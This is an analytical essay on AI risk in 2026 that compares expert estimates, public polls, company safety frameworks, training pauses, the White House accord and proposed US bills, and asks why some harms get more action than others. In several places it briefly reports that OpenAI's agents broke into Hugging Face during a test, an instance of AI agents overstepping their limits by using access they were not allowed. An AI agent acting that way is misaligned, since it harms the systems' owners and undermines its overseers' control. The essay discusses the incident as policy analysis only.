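In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. He also said that the risk from present models is low, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

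Both figures are personal judgements. They are also much stronger claims than the 10% median in the AI Impacts survey, because the survey question had no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, told CBS News that the chance of losing control of machines over the next few decades is "way above 50%" if companies race to build them without restraint. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the same reporters that today's systems are nowhere near matching people's general capabilities.

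In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims must be disprovable. If everyone is alive in 2036, Hubinger can say that the outcome he gave a 90% chance happened. This is a fair criticism of any single estimate, but it applies less to a forecaster who makes hundreds of predictions, since about one in ten of the events she calls 10% likely should happen.

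### What the public expects

More Americans expect AI to destroy jobs than expect almost any other harm pollsters have asked about. In June 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). AI experts were less pessimistic in Pew's earlier surveys. Only 39% of them expected fewer jobs, and 56% of them, but only 17% of the public, thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years.

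Many Americans also expect AI to harm people's creativity and relationships. In a June 2025 Pew survey, 53% of American adults said AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively, while 16% said it would improve it. Half said AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5% said it would make them better. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that about half of Americans expect AI to worsen relationships between doctors and patients.

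Polls that ask about extinction also get high figures. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 Americans for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% said somewhat or very likely, and that 63% thought people would probably lose control of AI. If the answers are taken at face value, about as many Americans expect AI to destroy humanity as expect a decline in creative thinking.

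That is hard to believe, and the words "somewhat likely" are probably part of the reason. One person may use them to mean a 60% chance, while another may mean 10% because that seems high for something so terrible. In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. This doesn't prove that respondents exaggerated their fears, since giving up a chatbot would not save humanity, but it is a reason not to treat 53% as the share of people who live in fear of extinction.

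In September 2026, the company Public First polled more than 2,000 people for Politico in each of six countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain) and gave them more precise answers to choose from. Between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. But on average only 12% thought this almost certain, and about 26% chose "moderate". Without the people who chose "moderate", the 55% to 65% would fall to about a third.

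Dima's *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (2026) notes that respondents in that poll were also more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs than to create them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov poll of 2,051 Americans that same week, found that most were worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, and even more were worried about people using it to do harm. AI researchers rank these concerns in the same order, placing dangerous groups and authoritarian rulers well above machines with the wrong goals.

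### Who asked, and how

Answers to questions about what to do depend even more on wording. In early September 2026, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would pause advanced AI until a regulator had set rules and would ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Politico's poll instead asked people to choose between pausing to reduce the risks and continuing for significant benefits. More people chose the pause in all six countries, but its share was only 45% to 51%. People seem less keen on a pause when the question mentions the benefits of continuing, though the two polls also differed in what they proposed and whom they asked.

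The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. It found that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or opposed developing it at all. That figure combines people who would accept superintelligence after careful testing with people who never want it. The AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter rules, found that 83% of Americans want to regulate AI or slow it down, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. This figure may include people who support regulation but don't want a slowdown.

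Campaign groups choose which questions to ask and which results to publicise, though the answers they get are not necessarily false. Pew's main funder is the Pew Charitable Trusts, and Pew takes no position on policy. News organisations have less reason to favour one side, but human extinction makes a better headline than a slight decline in the quality of friendships.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. The size of both groups depends heavily on whether a survey offers a middle option. When Pew offered one in June 2026, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. If Pew had made that 37% choose, either group could have grown a lot.

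Concern about AI varies with politics, at least in the United States. In a September 2026 YouGov poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Many Americans in the same poll also expected big benefits, so people can see serious risks in AI without wanting to give it up.

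The table below compares concerns across the main surveys. Figures in different columns measure different things, so only figures of the same kind within the same column are comparable. A blank means there is no comparable figure.

| Concern | Saeri and colleagues: chance of catastrophe by 2030, with safeguards | AI Impacts: researchers who see substantial or extreme concern | Pew: American adults who expect it | Other public polls |
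|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information | 5–10% | 83% | | |
| Weapons and other misuse | 12% | 69–72% | | Worries more people than AI acting alone (CBS) |
| Concentrated or authoritarian power | 11% | 69–72% | | |
| Job losses and inequality | 11% | 69–72% (inequality) | 71% (fewer jobs) | More expect losses than gains (Politico) |
| Loss of purpose or devalued effort | 5–10% | Over 30% (2023) | | |
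| Less creative thinking | | | 53% (2025) | |
| Weaker relationships | | Over 30% (2023) | 50% (2025) | |
| Loss of human agency | 5–10% | | | |
| Misaligned or uncontrollable AI | 9% | 46% | | 63% think loss of control likely (Yahoo News) |
| Extinction | | Median chance of 10%, including permanent disempowerment | | 53% think it likely (Yahoo News); 55–65% see at least a moderate risk (Politico) |

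## Which concerns have led to action?

Actions are a better guide than survey answers to which harms companies and governments take seriously, because delaying a product or passing a law means giving something up. By December 2026, they had done most about weapons, hacking and loss of control over AI systems. They had done much less about jobs, and almost nothing about people losing skills or purpose, or about culture becoming less varied.

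### What the public statements ask for

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement mentioned no other harm from AI. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the organisers kept it short because they thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks.

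The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. It has more than 70,000 signatures. Its introduction lists economic obsolescence, disempowerment and the loss of freedom, dignity and control alongside extinction. Requiring scientific consensus would do little about some of these concerns, since scientists could agree that a machine was safe and controllable even if it put everyone out of work. People could object on those grounds only through the requirement for public support.

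The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) covers the social harms most fully. Its 33 principles include sharing the gains from AI broadly, protecting family and friendship, and designing AI that doesn't enfeeble its users. Dawn reported that the coalition behind it ranged from the conservative Steve Bannon to progressives, trade unions and faith groups. Such a wide coalition probably needed vague wording, since a union and a free-market conservative can both want prosperity "shared broadly" but disagree about the taxes that would share it.

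"Pacing the Frontier", a letter from July 2026, warns that AI research done by machines could speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing that research, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,224 signatures from employees of AI companies, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. By one count, the signers included about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

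Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, thought the letter far too mild. He wrote that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, somebody would close it at once. Zvi replied that the letter was deliberately ambiguous, because fewer people would have signed a blunter one. These statements are therefore a poor guide to what else worries their signatories. Amodei, for example, signed both the 2023 sentence and the 2026 letter, and neither mentions jobs, which he has written about at length.

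### What developers have to test

An AI company's safety framework lists in advance the abilities that would require extra safeguards in a model. One might be the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The company tests each new model for these abilities and is supposed to add the safeguards before releasing a model that has them.

OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The revision removed persuasion from the list. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September.

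The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers of the most powerful models who sign it must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large risks to health, safety, rights or society. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers could study job losses or fading skills as part of the search for other risks, though the code does not name either.

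None of these documents makes a model's release depend on whether it will put people out of work, weaken their skills or make their writing more alike. Companionship is a partial exception, because OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance on its chatbot to its standard safety tests, though not to the framework itself.

Writers on AI risk have a longer list of concerns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that Yoshua Bengio led for a group of governments, covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as labour markets and human autonomy. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which is 20,000 words long (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*), discusses machines that escape control, people who use AI to kill or to seize power, mass unemployment, extreme wealth, and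 the loss of human purpose.

Amodei's requests to legislators cover less than his concerns do. In June he asked for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic addressed jobs in a separate proposal for capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net. The split is sensible because a developer can check before release whether a model helps people make a pathogen, but not how many accountants employers will dismiss over the next five years. Still, it means Anthropic wants governments to be able to block a model that could help people make a pathogen, but to deal with lost careers by compensating people afterwards.

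Even the tests that exist may not restrain a company much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi suspects that a determined company could game any requirement for risk reports. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept another for its own use. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, in February 2026. A risk's inclusion in a framework shows that the company considers it worth measuring, but is weaker evidence that the company would stop development because of it.

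### Rules on work, companions and culture

California has a law against firing people on an AI system's decision alone. It protects workers from losing their livelihoods because of a software error that no person reviewed. However, a human employer can still decide to replace fifty clerks with software that does the job better. The law would also offer little protection if managers approved every recommendation the software made.

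The EU's rules for AI systems that help decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss require human oversight. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which the code of practice supports, have applied since August 2025.

Governments have moved faster on AI companions. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable some of their customisable characters beforehand, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (July 2026). Chinese regulators' December 2025 draft told companies not to design services to replace social contact or encourage dependence, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use.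 Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to follow a protocol when a user talks about suicide. Operators must also remind users known to be minors that they are talking to a machine, at least every three hours.

These rules address dependence only in individual users. They would not help someone whose friends stay at home with machine companions.

The largest payment related to concerns about culture has come from a court case. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, because it had downloaded pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal. The settlement therefore pays writers for past copying but doesn't protect them from a machine that competes with them for readers. The copyright chapter in the EU code doesn't protect them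 from this competition either.

Governments have adopted measures on income and ownership, but for reasons other than AI. Ireland began paying 2,000 artists €325 a week in 2022 to help the arts recover from the pandemic. The United States puts $1,000 into an investment account for every child born from 2025 to 2028. If that grew by 5% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $2,400 when the child turned 18. The accounts are a working example of giving everyone capital, but the amount is far too small to replace a wage. No large country appears to have given people a lasting income or a share of ownership in response to AI.

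### The pauses of 2026

The actions that set AI companies back most in 2026 were delays and pauses. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in August the company announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

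Anthropic put off the main training of its next model from November to January, though no incident had forced it to. Amodei revealed the delay on 30 November in a second part to his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and said the company needed the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, the delay would use up about half its lead.

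Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This is a first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human guidance. He wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

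Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's offer to slow down hopelessly inadequate. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85. If it takes six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, as he supposes, six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days to between 12 and 18 months. The true delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

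Outsiders cannot check the pause either. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in documents for its stock market listing before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. But a false statement there carries legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something.

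All these delays concerned weapons, hacking, security or control. No company appears to have held back a model because of the jobs it might destroy or the skills people might lose.

### The accord, the warnings and the bills

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It commits them to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures, which helps if the procedures are good and cover the harm in question.

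Some company leaders began to describe the danger more broadly in November. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He found it hard to imagine people controlling a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. He also criticised the assumptions that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to build it safely. He wanted a future in which all people have more agency, which would require the whole industry to change course.

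Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar argument on 30 November. They proposed limiting how intelligent machines may become relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned machine if they could not understand it. Their proposal comes closer to the worry about gradual disempowerment than any of the safety frameworks do.

OpenAI's proposed way of setting the limits is less convincing. It would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, as hard as guessing among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity means a more capable model, but it doesn't measure how many decisions people have handed over to the model. A country could therefore depend completely on machines that stayed well within the limits.

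Neither Wang nor OpenAI committed to a date or a number. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that members of Congress responded to Wang's post by demanding a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in September that would do both and create a federal AI department, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

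The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill with support from both parties, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could have to pay $20 million a day. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. But the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it.

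Neither bill had passed by the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats had just won both houses of Congress in an election in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. It describes plans for incident reports, audits of self-improving AI and powers to halt dangerous models, but mentions no comparable plan for wages or ownership.

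### Why some concerns get more action

| Concern | Rules | Company tests and delays |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and hacking | EU code, California's frontier law, export controls | Tests before release; delayed and suspended models |
| Loss of control | EU code, California's frontier law | Tests before release; training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Manipulation | EU code | Google DeepMind tests for it; OpenAI took persuasion out of its framework |
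| Dependence on AI companions | China, California | Some tests for emotional reliance |
| Job losses | California on firing; EU rules postponed | None known |
| Artists' livelihoods | Copyright law | A $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books |
| Loss of skill, purpose or cultural variety | None known | None known |

Some harms have led to more action than others partly because they are easier to test for. Engineers can find out in a week whether a model can break into a computer, but finding out whether it will erode doctors' judgement would mean following doctors for years, by which time the model would be obsolete. Ease of testing cannot be the whole explanation, however, because OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion even though researchers can measure it in a 14-minute conversation.

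Concerns are also more likely to lead to action when someone is clearly responsible. Hugging Face knew which computers the agents had entered, and OpenAI could trace the agents to its own test. The authors in the copyright case could name the books and the company that had copied them. By contrast, if 10,000 firms each hired five fewer graduates because AI did the routine work, 50,000 people would start their careers late or never. None of them could say which firm would have hired them, and no firm would have done anything wrong.

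Laws written around incidents also fail to cover slow harms. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A society that lost its engineers over forty years would suffer far more than that, but not in a single incident. The Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident, but such a gradual loss would have no clear date from which to count them.

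I think commercial incentives are at least as important a reason. A company can stop its model from hacking and still sell nearly everything that customers want, but stopping it from replacing paid work would mean giving up much of what they pay for. Companies therefore have good reason to support tests for hacking and to leave unemployment to the government.

The table may also make governments look more neglectful than they are. Unemployment insurance, public schools and inheritance taxes already address some of the social harms, though none were designed with AI in mind and most rely on taxes from people with jobs. There is no similar long-established protection against a new biological weapon.

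### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some researchers blame this pattern on too much talk of extinction. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that such letters draw attention to hypothetical disasters and away from harms that companies already cause, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands.

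The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, said society has to deal with both that risk and more immediate ones. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment among the immediate risks that people were already dealing with. This shows that someone can care about both, but attention and money are limited, so concern for one could still leave less for the other.

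*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that warnings about existential risk do not distract the public from present harms. It is weaker evidence about legislators and funders, who have to choose what to spend time and money on. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but its stated priorities were security and crime, which also involve present harms.

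Most of the action in the table also concerns things AI can already do. OpenAI paused training because its agents had broken into a real company, and no law has yet banned superintelligence. If other concerns have drawn action away from jobs and skills, they are mainly hacking and weapons.

The other charge is that warnings serve the companies that issue them. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that rules aimed at firms with many lawyers let those firms write the rules and shut out rivals. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this objection. It would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and, if offered to others, had earned at least $500 million in the previous year, so a new company would be exempt until it was already large. But a waiting period that applied equally to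 every leading company would tend to preserve their current ranking, which benefits whichever is ahead.

Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy the shares that day. However, in his second essay, Amodei opposes any weakening of the law that lets people sue AI companies for carelessness, even though such lawsuits could cost Anthropic a great deal. Hinton, Bengio and state legislators, who don't run AI companies, have given similar warnings. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called the summer's incidents a "warning shot".

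A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it, so that person's motive is weak evidence against it. The charge that a company is warning people for profit is a better reason to doubt the remedies it proposes than its description of the danger. It is also a reason to check which dangers those remedies leave out.
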